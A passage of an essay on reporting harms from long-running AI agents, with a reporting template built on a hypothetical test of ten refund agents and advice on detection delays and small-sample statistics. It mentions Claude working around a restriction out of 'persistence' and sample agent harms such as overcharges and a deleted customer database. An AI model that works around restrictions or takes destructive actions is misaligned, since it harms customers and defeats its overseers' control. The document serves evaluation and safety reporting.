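Running time may not be the best measure of when a harm occurred in this task. If the agent starts afresh on each randomly chosen page, the relevant measure is how many pages with sensitive forms it had visited, and the harm could have occurred on the first. Anthropic attributes the cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to "persistence," meaning that the model looks for another way when it can't complete a task as given. That suggests recording how many times the agent had already failed when it broke the restriction, because a harm in hour 10 might have more to do with the twentieth failed attempt than with ten hours of work.

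Slow detection also distorts trends. Suppose one harm occurs every day and each takes 72 days to find. A report published on October 9 would list no harms after July 29, and a chart of harms by date would make the problem appear solved. A company should mark the most recent period as incomplete or leave it out of the trend.

Anthropic says it withheld some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organizations' systems, and because those organizations asked it to. These are good reasons not to name a server or describe a flaw, but a report could still give the running time, the number of comparable runs and the delay before detection, since these would seldom identify anyone.

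### A reporting template

A report on a long-running agent could fit on one page. This version uses the ten refund agents, with invented details where the example didn't supply them:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting condition | Empty memory and no unanswered requests, in all ten runs |
| Resets | None |
| Deployment horizon | 30 days |
| Exposure | 10 runs and 180 agent-days; five runs reached day 30 |
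| Harms on day 1 | 2 minor, in 10 agent-days |
| Harms on days 2 to 7 | 1 minor and 1 serious, in 49 agent-days |
| Harms on days 8 to 30 | 3 minor, in 121 agent-days |
| Expected harms per 30-day run | 0.82 |
| Chance of any harm within 30 days | 63% |
| Blocked attempts | None; the test had no monitor that could block actions |
| Why observation ended | 5 planned ends, 2 shutdowns, 1 collapse, 2 still running |
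| Detection | People reviewed all records; the longest delay was four days |
| Trend at the cut-off | 4 harms in the first 80 agent-days and 3 in the last 100; too few to establish a fall |

Evaluators should report severity separately from the number of harms, because the count can hide it. Seven small overcharges give the same count as six small overcharges and a deleted customer database, but the second set is worse. If a collapse harms someone, evaluators should list it both as a harm and as the reason the run ended.

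The trend matters most to operators who plan to run the agent for longer than the test. If harms were still becoming more common on day 30, the report shouldn't give a rate for day 60. If the agent went through compactions, resets or a model replacement, the report should also list when these happened, so readers can see whether harms followed them.

### Cost, small numbers and the choice of periods

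Filling in the template takes more work than reporting a single rate. Most agent software already records times, tokens and the reasons that runs end, so these items are easy to report. Finding the harms is harder. Anthropic made its search of 481 million transcripts manageable by first running a simple scan for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. A smaller company could review every record from the first day of each run and a random sample of later records, as long as it published the sampling rates and weighted the results accordingly.

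Rates based on only a few harms are uncertain. Two harms in ten agent-days give a rate of 0.20 a day, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.72, which overlaps the interval for days 8 to 30 (0.005 to 0.07). If the agents' rate had been constant, two or more of the seven harms would still have fallen on day 1 about 5% of the time. The refund test therefore suggests that the agents were riskier at the start but doesn't prove it. For a period without any harm, the evaluator should report an upper limit from the rule of three, not a rate of zero. When harms are very rare, the evaluator may have to combine periods and describe each serious harm individually.

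An evaluator who chooses the periods after seeing the results can also make the same data look alarming or reassuring. In the refund test, the rate on day 1 was almost seven times the rate over the other 29 days. If the early period is the first ten days instead, the early rate is only 1.7 times the later one. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the periods before the test, preferably to match decisions the operator has to make, such as how long to keep extra staff on duty after a launch. A graph of the mean cumulative count needs no periods. Publishing the running time at which each harm occurred and each run ended, as in the table of ten runs, lets readers choose their own periods.
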